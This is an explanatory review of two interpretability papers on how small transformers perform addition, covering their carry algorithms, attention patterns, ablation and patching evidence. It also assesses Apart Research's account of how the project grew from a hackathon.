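# "Understanding Addition in Transformers" and the Reuse of Verified Circuits: Two Interpretability Papers from Apart Research

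## From a hackathon note to two papers

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a trained neural network's internal parts, as well as its answers, to try to work out what procedure it follows. Two papers that grew out of work at Apart Research, an organisation that runs weekend hackathons on AI safety, apply this approach to school arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) explained how a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, adds two whole numbers, and identified the sums it gets wrong. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied models that almost never make mistakes, worked out their algorithm, and copied trained addition models into larger models that also subtract.

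Quirke and colleagues say they chose arithmetic because proposed mechanisms are hard to verify for most of what a language model does. Nobody knows the correct procedure for most of those tasks, so a researcher has trouble telling a real mechanism from an explanation that happens to fit. With addition, anyone can compute the right answer, and the hard cases are easy to name in advance, so a sceptic can write questions that would expose a wrong explanation.

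But knowing the right answer doesn't reveal which method a network uses, because different procedures can produce identical answers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to interfere with the network's insides. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and colleagues had already reverse-engineered a one-layer network for modular addition, in which only the remainder counts, as on a clock face. The network had learned to turn the numbers into rotations around a circle, which is not how anyone learns addition at school.

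Experiments on small addition models need little compute. Quirke and Barez ran each of theirs in a few minutes on a single graphics processor. Memorisation is also easy to rule out, because there are 10 billion possible five-digit sums and their model was trained on about 1.8 million of them.

### The parts of the network

A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, and each place in the row is called a token position. In these models, every digit and every sign is a separate token. Quirke and Barez, in *Official Repository for Understanding Integer Addition in Transformers*, give the example 33357+82243=115600, which has twelve question tokens (the last is the equals sign) and six answer tokens. The model works from left to right and predicts the next token at each position. Each digit of the answer becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next digit.

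The network stores a list of numbers at every token position as its working memory for that position. Two kinds of component add to this list. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms only the information already at the current position. Each transformer layer consists of several attention heads running in parallel, followed by an MLP layer. The model in the first paper has one layer with three heads, and the accurate models in the follow-up mostly have two or three layers.

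The two digits of a column sit at different token positions, so an MLP layer can't add them until an attention head has brought them to the same position. Attention heads are therefore a natural place to start. The unit of analysis is the node, which is the computation of one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. A circuit is a set of connected nodes that together carry out a task.

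Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Here the loss on an answer digit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct digit. It is 0 if the model gave the correct digit a probability of 100%, about 0.01 for 99%, and about 2.3 if the model gave all ten digits equal probability. Each answer digit has its own loss, so a researcher can draw six learning curves for a five-digit sum instead of one. An average loss can hide rare failures, because a loss of 5 on one question in ten thousand adds only 0.0005 to the average.

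Ablation is the simplest way to intervene in a model. The researcher replaces a node's output with zero, or with its average over many questions, and sees what the model can no longer do. If ablating one head makes the model get sums that need a carry wrong but doesn't affect the others, then the model depends on that head for carrying. Ablation alone doesn't show how the head does this.

### Why the first digit is the hard one

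To add 445 and 555 on paper, one starts at the right. The units sum to 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The tens sum to 9, and the carry makes 10, which gives another 0 and another carry. The same happens in the hundreds, and the last carry becomes the leading 1 of 1000. A carry that travels like this through one or more digit pairs that each sum to 9 is a carry cascade.

If a single digit changes so that the question is 444 + 555, the answer becomes 0999 (the models pad their answers with a leading zero), and every digit differs from 1000. A model that outputs the highest digit first must therefore use the units column to choose between 0 and 1 for that digit. Quirke and Barez point out that the equals sign is the only token position where the model can do this after seeing the whole question.

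Having only one layer also limits the model. The heads read the tokens themselves, so a head at a later position can't use a carry that the network computed at an earlier one. For each answer digit, the three heads have to gather the necessary information about the lower columns again. The one-layer model could manage 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555.

Larger models have the same difficulty. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied pre-trained language models and found that a few attention heads handle carries, with different heads for carries of different lengths. They also found failures on long sums.

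### Quirke's sprint note

The first paper began as a solo entry in Alignment Jam #10 (Interpretability 3.0), one of the Apart sprints then called Alignment Jams. The entry, Quirke's (2023) *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, took up a question that Nanda and colleagues had left open. They had also trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition, using only 700 examples, and it "grokked", meaning that it first memorised its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, started getting unseen ones right. When they separated the loss by answer digit, each of the six digits had its own sudden drop. The order of the drops changed between training runs, although tokens 0 and 1 tended to come first. Fifteen-digit addition had sixteen drops. They did not explain why the digits behaved so differently.

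Quirke began with an analogy to a jigsaw puzzle. Sixty people sit around a table, each holding one piece, and none may talk or see the picture on the box. The four people with corner pieces can place them at once. The others can place theirs only when a neighbouring piece is already there, so the puzzle fills in from the edges with no one directing it. He supposed that a network learns in a similar way, picking up very simple tasks in parallel, some of which are useless until others have been learned.

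He proposed three base tasks for addition, each involving a single digit pair, and two compound tasks that link neighbouring columns. The first paper uses all five under shorter names, and the follow-up keeps the first two.

| Task | What it computes | 2023 note | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base add | The sum of a digit pair modulo 10, ignoring carries: 7 + 9 gives 6 | BaseAdd | BA | SA |
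| Simple carry | Whether a digit pair alone sums to 10 or more: yes for 5 + 5, no for 4 + 5 | ForceCarry | MC1 | SC |
| Sum-nine | Whether a digit pair sums to exactly 9, so that it passes on any carry it receives | Sum9 | MS9 | – |
| Use carry | Adds 1 to a column if the pair to its right has a simple carry | UseForceCarry | UC1 | – |
| Use sum-nine | Passes a carry on to the left when it reaches a pair that sums to 9 | UseSum9 | US9 | – |

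(A reader who looks up MS9 in the first paper will find a definition in which the two digits sum to 0. That is a misprint, and the pseudocode in the same paper tests for 9.)

The running example, 445 + 555, shows what each subtask contributes. Base Add alone gives 0990. Use Carry corrects the tens digit, because the units pair produces a simple carry, and the answer becomes 0900. It doesn't correct the hundreds digit, because the tens pair, 4 + 5, doesn't produce a simple carry. Getting to 1000 requires applying Use Sum-Nine repeatedly from right to left.

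Quirke predicted that base add would contribute about 50 percentage points to the model's accuracy on a digit, use carry 45 and use sum-nine 5. These figures don't apply to the units digit, which base add always gets right because no carry reaches it. The simple carry and sum-nine tasks improve accuracy only when a compound task uses them.

These figures come from counting digit pairs and are largely accurate. Of the 100 possible pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to exactly 9 and 45 sum to less. In the tens column, a carry arrives 45% of the time and is always a simple one, so the true split there is 55%, 45% and 0%. In the hundreds column it is 50.5%, 45% and 4.5%, and further left it settles at Quirke's numbers. But these frequencies are a property of addition and would apply to any learner that acquired the tasks one at a time, so they don't show whether the network learns that way.

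His explanations of what Nanda and colleagues had seen are more mixed. He argued that the order of the drops varies because three of the tasks improve accuracy independently, so the model can learn them in any order. This is plausible, though he left himself a reminder to check whether the order could differ from digit to digit. He explained the sixteen drops in fifteen-digit addition as one for base add, across all digits at once, and fifteen for use carry. But the answer to a fifteen-digit addition has sixteen digits, so the count fits the simpler explanation of one drop per answer digit equally well.

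The weakest explanation is for why tokens 0 and 1 come first. Quirke took token 0 to be the units digit, which needs only base add, and expected digits further left to take longer because they depend on more columns. Quirke and Barez later found that their model learned the leading digit of the answer much more quickly than the others, even though it depends on all the columns. That digit can only be 0 or 1, which must make it easier to learn.

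In the note, Quirke describes several experiments, "none of which have been carried out to date". He blames lack of time and his "low level of knowledge of neural net analysis". The plan is still sensible. To find the nodes responsible for simple carries, he proposes feeding the model sums in which every column carries, such as 33333 + 88888, and then sums in which only the third does, such as 22222 + 44944. He would see which neurons respond most strongly, set them to zero, and check that the carry disappears. He suggests testing sum-nine with questions like 12345 + 87654, where every pair sums to 9 and nothing carries, and use sum-nine with a short cascade, 00550 + 00450 = 01000. Under "Results", he lists the hypothesis and the experiments still to do.

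He also claimed, noting that he had not proved it, that any other way of dividing up addition would be equivalent to his. The circle-rotating network is a reason to be wary of such claims, but this one has held up fairly well. The follow-up replaces simple carry and sum-nine with a single value that can be yes, no or uncertain, where uncertain means that the pair sums to 9. This value contains the same information as the two it replaces.

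### Into print

Apart's sprints last a weekend. People whose results look promising can continue into a fellowship of several months, which offers mentoring and project management and aims at a publishable paper. Since late 2024, the Studio, a programme of four to six weeks, has come between the sprint and the fellowship.

Quirke continued the project with support from Apart Lab, as the fellowship was then known. Fazl Barez, who was affiliated with both Apart and the University of Oxford, became his co-author. They thank Apart's director, Esben Kran, for organising the hackathon, co-director Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier for comments on a draft, and Clement Neo for comments and help with the figures.

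The preprint came out in October 2023, the same year as the sprint. The jigsaw and the predicted gains of 50 and 5 points are still there, in an appendix. The experimental work is new: trained models, separate loss curves for each type of question, and ablations, including tests on more than a hundred hand-made questions of the kind proposed in the note. Quirke and Barez presented the paper as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, so later work usually cites it as Quirke and Barez (2024).

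Neo joined Quirke and Barez as a co-author of the follow-up, which appeared in February 2024 as "Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits". By July 2026 they had rewritten it under its present, more modest title, which doesn't mention trust, and had cut much of the argument about trust. They name no sprint as its origin, and it looks like a continuation of the first paper. In that paper's closing section, Quirke and Barez had called subtraction "a natural next step" and suggested starting a larger model from their "verified modules" for addition, then training it on multiplication. The follow-up combines the two ideas, with subtraction in place of multiplication.

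The first paper went through peer review at ICLR, a selective machine learning conference. The second, which makes the larger claims, is apparently still a preprint. ML Anthology's page for Philip Quirke lists only two conference papers: the ICLR paper and a position paper from NeurIPS 2025.

### A success story for donors

Apart Research used Quirke as a case study in a November 2025 funding appeal. According to the appeal, he went from "an IT professional with zero AI experience" to research project manager at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and then to research lead at Martian, an AI company. He produced five papers and secured $90,000 in grants, and he calls the experience a "transformation".

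The outline is correct. FAR.AI's profile, *Philip Quirke*, lists both jobs, and the follow-up paper now gives a Martian affiliation. The five papers presumably include preprints or workshop papers, since ML Anthology lists only two. According to the profile, his work as an "IT professional" included software architecture and development, data analysis, Agile coaching and managing teams of up to 30 people. He wrote in his note that he was new to neural networks, but he had long done technical work. Apart Research says it wants people with that kind of background, and wrote in 2025 that some 30% to 40% of sprint participants were mid-career technical people.

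Apart's own counts give a rough idea of how typical he is. In an appeal from around the start of 2024, Apart Research reported 19 sprints, 1,248 participants, 209 projects and 24 fellows, of whom 10 had finished their research. By November 2025 the totals were 45 sprints, more than 5,000 participants, 485 research reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 job placements. That is about one paper for every 22 reports and one for every five fellows. Both ratios are crude, because reports from recent sprints have had little time to become papers and some papers may not have started in a sprint.

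The paper count may be out of date. Apart Research gave it as 22 in mid-2025 and again in early 2026, after 55 events and more than 6,000 participants, even though the November appeal had announced a new paper at the main NeurIPS conference.

One case is enough to show that a hackathon project can lead to a conference paper. This one shows it more clearly than most because documents survive from each stage, including the untested hypothesis from the sprint and the conference paper that later tested it.

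A donor also needs to know how much of this would have happened without Apart, and this case is little help. Apart picked it from thousands of participants because it went well. Its programmes also select people by their results at every stage; the November appeal describes "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit". That may be a good use of limited mentoring time, but it means that the people who finish would tend to do well even if the mentoring added nothing. An experienced software architect who spends a weekend alone writing an eight-page theory of a neural network might well have found another way into the field. To estimate Apart's effect, the obvious comparison would be between fellows and sprint participants who narrowly missed a fellowship.

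Apart's appeals contain no such comparison, and most of their evidence of effect is self-reported. In the early 2024 appeal, for example, participants' own estimates show an average shift of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety. These participants had already chosen to spend a weekend on the subject.

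## The one-layer model: evidence from loss curves, attention and ablation

Quirke and Barez trained their one-layer, three-head model on a fresh batch of 64 five-digit sums at each step. They included extra carry cascades in the data, so the model's trouble with cascades isn't simply due to a lack of examples. Quirke and colleagues later found that making cascades more frequent sped up the training of one-layer models but did not lower their loss.

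The model also trains successfully with two or four heads. Quirke and Barez chose three because the resulting attention patterns were easiest to interpret.

### How the model computes a middle digit

Their account is most complete for the middle digits of the answer, which in a five-digit sum are the hundreds and the thousands. (A fifteen-digit sum has twelve middle digits.) Take the thousands. At the token position just before the model writes this digit, the three heads each attend to a different column of the question:

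- One head supplies the base add of the thousands pair, which has ten possible values.
- Another reports on the hundreds pair. Either it produces a simple carry, or it sums to exactly 9, or neither, so there are three possibilities.
- The last head reports whether the tens pair produces a simple carry.

That makes 10 x 3 x 2 = 60 combinations, and the MLP layer turns each one into a digit. Write s3, s2 and s1 for the sums of the thousands, hundreds and tens pairs. The rule is then:

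- if s2 ≥ 10, or if s2 = 9 and s1 ≥ 10, the digit is (s3 + 1) mod 10;
- otherwise it is s3 mod 10.

Two sums that differ in a single digit show where this works and where it breaks down.

| Input to the thousands digit | 455 + 555 | 445 + 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Base add of the thousands pair | 0 + 0 gives 0 | 0 + 0 gives 0 |
| Hundreds pair | 4 + 5 = 9: sum-nine | 4 + 5 = 9: sum-nine |
| Simple carry from the tens pair | 5 + 5 = 10: yes | 4 + 5 = 9: no |
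| Digit under the rule | 1 | 0 |
| Correct digit | 1 (the answer is 1010) | 1 (the answer is 1000) |

In the second sum, 445 + 555, the tens pair passes on a carry only because it receives one from the units. The rule doesn't use the units when computing the leading digit, so it gives 0 there instead of 1. The other digits are correctly 0, so the final answer is 0 instead of 1000.

The tens and units digits use shorter versions of the rule because they have fewer columns below them. The two highest digits seem to use a different method, which Quirke and Barez did not work out.

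### Loss curves and attention patterns

Quirke and Barez sorted the training questions by the operation they require (base add alone, a simple carry, or sum-nine) and plotted the loss on each answer digit separately. For the tens, hundreds and thousands digits, the first two kinds of question start with equally high loss. Both curves then fall quickly, with base add ahead. The sum-nine curve stays much noisier. Quirke and Barez suggest that training goes through "memorisation", "algorithm discovery" and "cleanup". The name "memorisation" fits poorly, because the model is hardly ever trained on the same question twice during that stage.

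This fits their account, but many other methods would produce the same result. Whatever mechanism a model uses, it can't correct a digit for a carry until it can compute the digit without one. The order in which models learn the digits also varies across studies. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learn addition from the highest digit downwards. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), Qiu, Li and colleagues trained a similar one-layer model and found that it learned the units digit first.

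The losses at the end of training are harder to reconcile with the account. The tens digit has the highest loss, at 0.046, even though the rule never gets that digit wrong. By question type, base-add questions end at 0.021 and sum-nine questions below 0.001, roughly the reverse of the expected order. Quirke and Barez call the figures by question type "not very informative", because the types differ so much in frequency. Small samples may also distort the losses, since a single question with a loss of 3 adds 0.047 to the average of a batch of 64.

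The attention patterns are more useful. From the equals sign onwards, each head attends to the two digits in one column, then moves one column to the right at each new token position. The two digits come from different numbers, so the plot shows two parallel sets of steps, which Quirke and Barez call a "double staircase". The heads are one column apart, so at most positions the model has information from three neighbouring columns. Ten-digit and fifteen-digit models show the same pattern.

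This limits the model regardless of what the MLP does. The thousands digit should be 1 for 445 + 555 and 0 for 444 + 555, but the two sums have identical thousands, hundreds and tens columns. A model that takes information only from those three columns must write the same digit in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. The model could avoid this only by also attending to the units column, too weakly for it to show up in a plot.

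An attention pattern shows which digits a head attends to, but not what the head computes from them. The pattern also depends on the number of heads in the model. With two heads, a single head covers several columns. With four, two of the heads have coinciding staircases, and removing either one raises the loss, so Quirke and Barez suppose that the two heads share one task.

### What the ablations add

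Quirke and Barez zeroed the model's working memory at each of the 18 token positions in turn. The loss rose to between 0.32 and 1.18 at the six positions from the equals sign to the tens digit of the answer, and stayed at about 0.07 at the rest. They then repeated the experiment on their hand-made questions plus 64 random ones and recorded which digits came out wrong. Zeroing each of the six positions mainly affected the digit that the model was about to write. At one position, for example, 97 answers had only that digit wrong, and the next most common error pattern occurred seven times.

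A one-layer model can't pass results from one position to a later one, so this outcome is close to guaranteed and is weaker evidence for separate digit-by-digit calculations than it looks. The eleven positions before the equals sign could not have mattered. Quirke and Barez describe the model as delaying its calculations until the last possible moment, and suggest that training may favour a "compact" algorithm. A simpler explanation is that anything the model computed earlier would be lost. This also explains why one of the follow-up's attempts to improve one-layer models failed. It replaced the equals sign with the word "equals" to give the model more steps before its first answer digit.

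Quirke and Barez tested the heads by ablating one at a time on questions that need only base add. Removing either of the two carry heads raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while removing the base-add head raised it to 3.7. A uniform guess would give a loss of 2.3, so without the base-add head the model gave high probability to wrong digits. A table in their appendix has somewhat different values (0.016 and 0.062 for the carry heads, 4.7 for the base-add head), but the contrast is the same.

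That is good evidence for the base-add head but much weaker evidence for the other two, because a head that detects carries and a head that does nothing useful should both have little effect on questions without carries. Quirke and Barez report that one carry head matters more than the other when they ablate each in turn, in line with how often the rule needs each one. They don't give the matching breakdown for questions with carries.

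Qiu and colleagues ablated each of three heads in a one-layer model that multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit, and measured the loss on three kinds of question. Ablating one head raised the loss to 5.6 on questions that need only the basic product. Ablating another raised it to 7.8 on questions with a carry, and ablating the third raised it to 6.2 on questions where the carry causes a further carry. The loss did not exceed 1.3 for any other combination of head and question type. An equally clear result for addition would make the case for the carry heads much stronger.

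Quirke and Barez trained a second one-layer model with a different random seed and optimiser, and a plus sign in front of each answer. It had the same kind of attention pattern and could also handle a carry through one 9 but not a longer cascade. An automated search found nodes for base add, simple carry and sum-nine, but could not identify the purpose of some others. Quirke and Barez conclude that transformers trained on addition converge on a consistent algorithm, but two models with the same architecture and training task are weak evidence for that.

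"Understanding Addition in Transformers" acknowledges that it doesn't explain how the model calculates the highest two digits. At the equals sign, the model uses all three heads in a way that the middle-digit rule doesn't require. The ten-thousands digit also trains faster than the middle digits, whatever the seed or the length of the sum. The paper assumes that the extra computation allows a better algorithm there.

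The other gap is the MLP's 60-case lookup. Quirke and Barez point out that the MLP is large enough to store 60 cases without interference, but they did not test whether it does. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) gives some reason to doubt it. Kruthoff trained one-layer models on three-digit sums and also found staircase attention, but the heads in his models add the vectors that represent the two digits. The result for 2 + 1 still differs from the result for 3 + 0, and the rest of the network has to treat them as the same sum. If the heads in Quirke and Barez's model work in the same way, the MLP receives many more than 60 distinct inputs and performs part of the computation that they attribute to the heads.

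### How often the rule should fail

Neither paper calculates how often the published pseudocode should fail on random five-digit sums. The calculation is short and tests the whole account.

The rule fails when two adjacent pairs each sum to 9 and a carry arrives from below. Such a cascade starts with a column that sums to 10 or more, with two columns that sum to 9 immediately to its left. The probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.0045. The starting column can be the units, the tens or the hundreds. No two of these cases can occur in the same sum, because one column would have to sum to 9 and to at least 10. The total is 3 x 0.0045 = 1.35%, or about one sum in 74. (This applies the rule to all six answer digits. The pseudocode as printed returns only five, and without the leading digit the rate would be 0.90%.)

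In the follow-up, Quirke and colleagues retrained the one-layer model and tested it on a million questions. It got 12,621 wrong, or 1.26% (95% confidence interval 1.24% to 1.28%). If the questions were random, that is close to the predicted rate, though the difference is too large to be chance. The model may sometimes get a cascade right, or its method for the highest two digits may be slightly better than the rule. The method can't be much better, because if the model never made a cascade error in those two digits, only errors in the thousands digit would remain, and the rate would drop to 0.45%.

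The measured rate also helps settle a disagreement between the two papers. In its July 2026 version, the follow-up describes the one-layer model as using only base add and simple carry, without sum-nine. Such a model would fail whenever a carry reached a single pair summing to 9. This can start in four places, each with a probability of 0.045, and the total after subtracting overlaps is 17.4%. That is almost 14 times the measured rate, so the first paper's account looks right on this point.

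The follow-up's example of 555 + 446 shows the difference. It gives the model's answer as 0901 (the correct answer is 1001). Base add and simple carry alone produce 0901, whereas the first paper's pseudocode produces 0001. Yet the follow-up states that the model fails when a carry passes through two or more digits, which matches the first paper's rule and not the simpler one. The example may be an illustration that nobody checked against a trained model.

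An overall error rate can't confirm each step of the mechanism. The rule also predicts which sums fail, which digit is wrong and in which direction, so checking those predictions against a list of the 12,621 wrong answers would be a much stricter test.

### Comparison with other adders

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues gave a more complete explanation of a network that added numbers modulo 113. The network represented each number *a* as an angle, 2π*ka*/113, for several values of *k*, and used trigonometric identities to obtain the sine and cosine of the sum of two angles. It then scored each candidate answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. Nanda and colleagues found this method by studying the trained weights, without having guessed it in advance.

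Quirke and Barez instead started with the subtasks they thought any correct method would need, then looked for them in the model. This approach shows which information goes where, but not how the network represents it. Base add is itself addition modulo 10, so the model could be doing it by rotation, and their experiments don't rule this out.

Kruthoff's work is the closer parallel. His one-layer models never reached perfect accuracy, and he found their MLP hard to reverse-engineer. His two-layer models reached perfect accuracy and were easier to understand. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column and separates sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more. Attention in the second layer determines which columns need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it.

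Kruthoff's evidence for that last step is unusually direct. When he ablated the final MLP, accuracy stayed at 89% or higher on digits that needed no carry but fell to 14% or lower on digits that needed one. He then added 1 to the wrong digits by hand, which made 86% to 100% of them correct, so the model had done everything except the carry. Quirke and Barez have no comparable test of their MLP. Kruthoff's set-up was easier in one respect, though, because his main models produced all the answer digits at once instead of from left to right.

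Qiu and colleagues partly dispute the account in their one-layer study. They use almost the same subtasks and also attribute the noisy loss on cascades to each head covering only a few columns. But their three-head model got 99.9% of 10,000 random sums right, making about ten errors where the pseudocode would make about 135. Their models with four or more heads were 100% accurate, whereas Quirke and colleagues saw no improvement in one-layer models with four or five heads.

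These findings may be compatible if a head can use more than one column. The limit on cascades would then still be the number of columns that the model can draw on. Qiu and colleagues report 98.7% for two heads, almost exactly what a rule covering three columns would achieve. Their results for three and four heads match the 99.91% and 99.995% that rules covering four and five columns would reach. So these models behave as if they could use one more column than they have heads. This may be a coincidence, and it doesn't fit their one-head model, which did better than a two-column rule would.

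Some much larger models have a similar weakness. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two older open language models that write numbers one digit at a time. On three-digit sums, both models did poorly on the first digit of the answer when the tens digits summed to 9, and did well otherwise. Baeumel and colleagues infer that these models look only one column ahead, while Quirke and Barez's small model looks two ahead.

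"Understanding Addition in Transformers" also reports that this explanation predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. That prediction treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. But 9 is the most common sum, at 10% of pairs, so the prediction should be about 95%, and three of the four measurements are clearly above that. The targeted questions are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the overall match.

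A one-layer model can add perfectly if it writes the lowest digit of the answer first. AdderBoard, a public leaderboard that Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, ranks the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers, and its rules allow reversed digits. Several one-layer models on it score 100% with fewer than 100 trained parameters. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a 57-parameter model that reads and writes the lowest digit first and answered all 10,010 test questions correctly.

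When the model writes the lowest digit first, the digits already written can replace a second layer. If a written digit is smaller than the sum of its pair, that column produced a carry. For example, if the model wrote 0 for 4 + 5, a carry must have come into that column and another gone out. The model therefore needs to check only the previous column, however long the cascade. An AI research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) designed a five-parameter, one-layer adder that works out carries only from the digits already written. Quirke and colleagues kept the usual order, highest digit first, and added a second layer instead.

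## The accurate adders: evidence from causal tests on many models

Unlike a one-layer model, a two-layer model has heads that can read what an earlier layer computed at previous token positions, so it can start working out carries before the question ends. Quirke and colleagues found that two heads per layer were not enough, but three were. After 30,000 batches, which took about 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor, their five-digit model had a loss of 0.000000023, compared with about 0.008 for one layer. They enriched the training data with rare hard cases, such as long carry cascades.

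### What "known-good" and "verified" mean

In 2024, Quirke and colleagues proposed a standard for such models, which they called "known-good". Researchers must understand the model's circuits and have identified and tested the edge cases, and the model must make almost no errors in a million questions. The limit was zero errors in February 2024 and one by July 2024. In the July 2026 version, a model counts as accurate if it gets fewer than ten wrong.

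The change matters less than it may seem. A model with no errors in a million questions could still have a true error rate of up to 3.7 per million (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a model with nine errors, the upper end is 17 per million.

The choice of questions matters more. In a ten-digit sum, the longest possible cascade starts in the units and runs through nine pairs of digits that each sum to 9. Such a cascade occurs about 4.5 times in ten billion random sums, so a million random questions would almost certainly not include one. That is a good reason for the standard to require separate tests of edge cases.

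According to a footnote in the paper, "verified" in its original title means supported by experiments, not formally proved. By contrast, Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, formally proved four properties of a circuit that closes quotation marks, using a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. The proof covers a fixed set of 1,280 prompts and applies to a circuit that Somani had rebuilt with a small symbolic program in place of learned attention, not to the original model.

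In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) extracted circuits from vision models and proved that the circuits agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that such methods currently work only on small models.

The adders are small, though, so a single modern graphics processor could probably run all 10 billion five-digit sums through one of them in a few days. That would show whether the model's answers are always right, but not how it computes them.

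### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps base add (SA) and replaces simple carry and sum-nine with the three-state carry (ST):

- 1 if the pair sums to 10 or more, so that it certainly produces a carry;
- 0 if the pair sums to 8 or less, so that it certainly doesn't;
- U, for uncertain, if the pair sums to exactly 9, so that it produces a carry only if it receives one.

The units pair is never uncertain, because no carry can reach it. If it sums to 9, its value is 0. The accompanying text makes clear that the units value can be 0 or 1, but the printed formula, taken literally, always makes it 0, which would give 0993 for 555 + 448.

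A rule called TriAdd combines two of these values. If the value for the higher pair is 0 or 1, TriAdd returns it. If it is U, TriAdd returns the value for the lower pair. Applying the rule all the way down to the units gives the resolved carry (SV), which is the true carry out of a column. With the columns numbered from 0 at the units:

- SV0 = ST0
- SV1 = TriAdd(ST1, ST0)
- SV2 = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST2, ST1), ST0)

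Each answer digit is the base add of its column plus the resolved carry from the column to its right, modulo 10. The leading digit is the resolved carry out of the highest column.

In 555 + 448, the model has already read 555 when the second number begins. The first 4 completes the hundreds pair, which sums to 9, so its value is U. The next 4 completes the tens pair, which is also U, and combining the two still gives U. At this point the answer could begin with 0 or 1. The 8 then completes the units pair, which sums to 13, so its value is 1. TriAdd(U, 1) is 1, which resolves both uncertain columns.

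| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Base add (SA) | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-state carry (ST) | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry out of the column (SV) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry received from the right | 1 | 1 | none |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The resolved carry out of the hundreds column supplies the leading 1, and the answer is 1003.

This always works because a pair that sums to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives, so the carry out of a column depends on the nearest pair, at that column or to its right, that doesn't sum to 9. Repeated use of TriAdd finds that pair. The result is the same whichever neighbouring values the model combines first, so a network can arrange the work in more than one way.

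The algorithm's central idea is familiar from computer hardware, though Quirke and colleagues call the algorithm novel. A carry-lookahead adder, a standard circuit in processors, labels each column by whether it generates a carry, passes one on or blocks it, and combines the labels in the same way as the algorithm. Evidence that a transformer learns to do this from examples would be new.

They also wrote the algorithm in Python and ran it on a million additions, and it got every one right. This tests whether the algorithm adds correctly, not whether the network uses it. A Python version of the method taught in schools would also get every answer right, but that wouldn't be evidence that the network uses the school method.

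### Two hypotheses that didn't survive

This was the third algorithm that Quirke and colleagues proposed for their five-digit model. They first assumed that the model used simple carry and sum-nine, like the one-layer model, but somehow more accurately. The leading digit would then be 1 if the highest pair carries, or if the highest pair sums to 9 and the next one carries, and so on down to the units, giving five alternatives. They dropped this hypothesis because the model seemed to have too few useful nodes before the first answer digit to check all five.

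They acknowledge that this was an intuition about space, not an experimental result. The final algorithm does a logically equivalent calculation more compactly.

The next, even more compact hypothesis was that the model stores the full sum of each digit pair, a number from 0 to 18, and adds carries from the right until every column is exact. It would then have computed all the answer digits by the equals sign. Experiments ruled this out by showing that the model computes each base add just before it writes the digit.

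According to the paper, the hypothesis reflected human ideas of good code. At the equals sign, the model only needs to know whether the leading digit is 0 or 1. It learns the digit-by-digit base add early in training, when most of its progress comes from easy questions, and later training does not make it reorganise a method that works.

The researchers built the third hypothesis step by step to fit their ablation results. Its agreement with those results is therefore not independent evidence, and the hypothesis needed other tests.

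### The evidence in 2024

The ablations showed that the five-digit model relied on 19 attention-head nodes and 15 MLP nodes, spread over nine token positions. One head, at the last digit of the question, affected the top four digits of the answer but not the last two, as would be expected if it supplies the carry from the units to digits further left. The tens digit also needs that carry, but another head recomputes it later, and the units digit needs no carry.

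To see what individual heads compute, Quirke and colleagues used principal component analysis, which reduces long lists of numbers to the few directions in which they vary most. They plotted a head's output for many questions, one dot per question, and coloured each dot by the three-state carry of the relevant pair. For several heads, the dots formed three clusters, for 0, 1 and U. Two heads gave only two clusters, as expected from the July 2026 definitions, because both heads deal with the units pair, whose carry is never uncertain.

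Clusters show that a head's output contains the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the carry was readable from larger models' internal activations, but swapping in activations from a problem with a different carry never produced the predicted answer on 64 test pairs. This kind of test can therefore fail even when the information is present, though the failure doesn't prove that the models ignore it, because the swaps may have been in the wrong places.

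The swapping technique is called activation patching. A researcher records a node's output on one question, then replaces the node's output on a second question with it. If the node supplies a carry, the second answer should change as if it used the first question's carry. This test is more specific than ablation, because almost any kind of damage can produce a wrong answer.

Quirke and colleagues used activation patching in February 2024 and reported that the results were consistent with their hypothesis for every node. But the findings were narrower than the claims. For example, they had proposed that one head at the equals sign combines the carries from the lowest four digit pairs. Patching showed that this head responds to the thousands pair and supplies a carry for the leading digit, but not that it combines carries.

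The pseudocode also places that head in the first layer, which is a problem because the head would then have the same limit as those of the one-layer model. It could combine four pairs only by reading all eight digits directly, and the patching linked it to just two. So the combining probably happens in the second layer, as it does in Kruthoff's two-layer models. The July 2026 version keeps the pseudocode's first-layer placement.

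The 2024 work covered seven accurate models. The six-digit adder followed the same logic as the five-digit one, but it used different heads at the early positions and needed only one head for a base add instead of two. Small changes to the training set-up could move a task to a different node, and the researchers then had to adjust their tests by hand.

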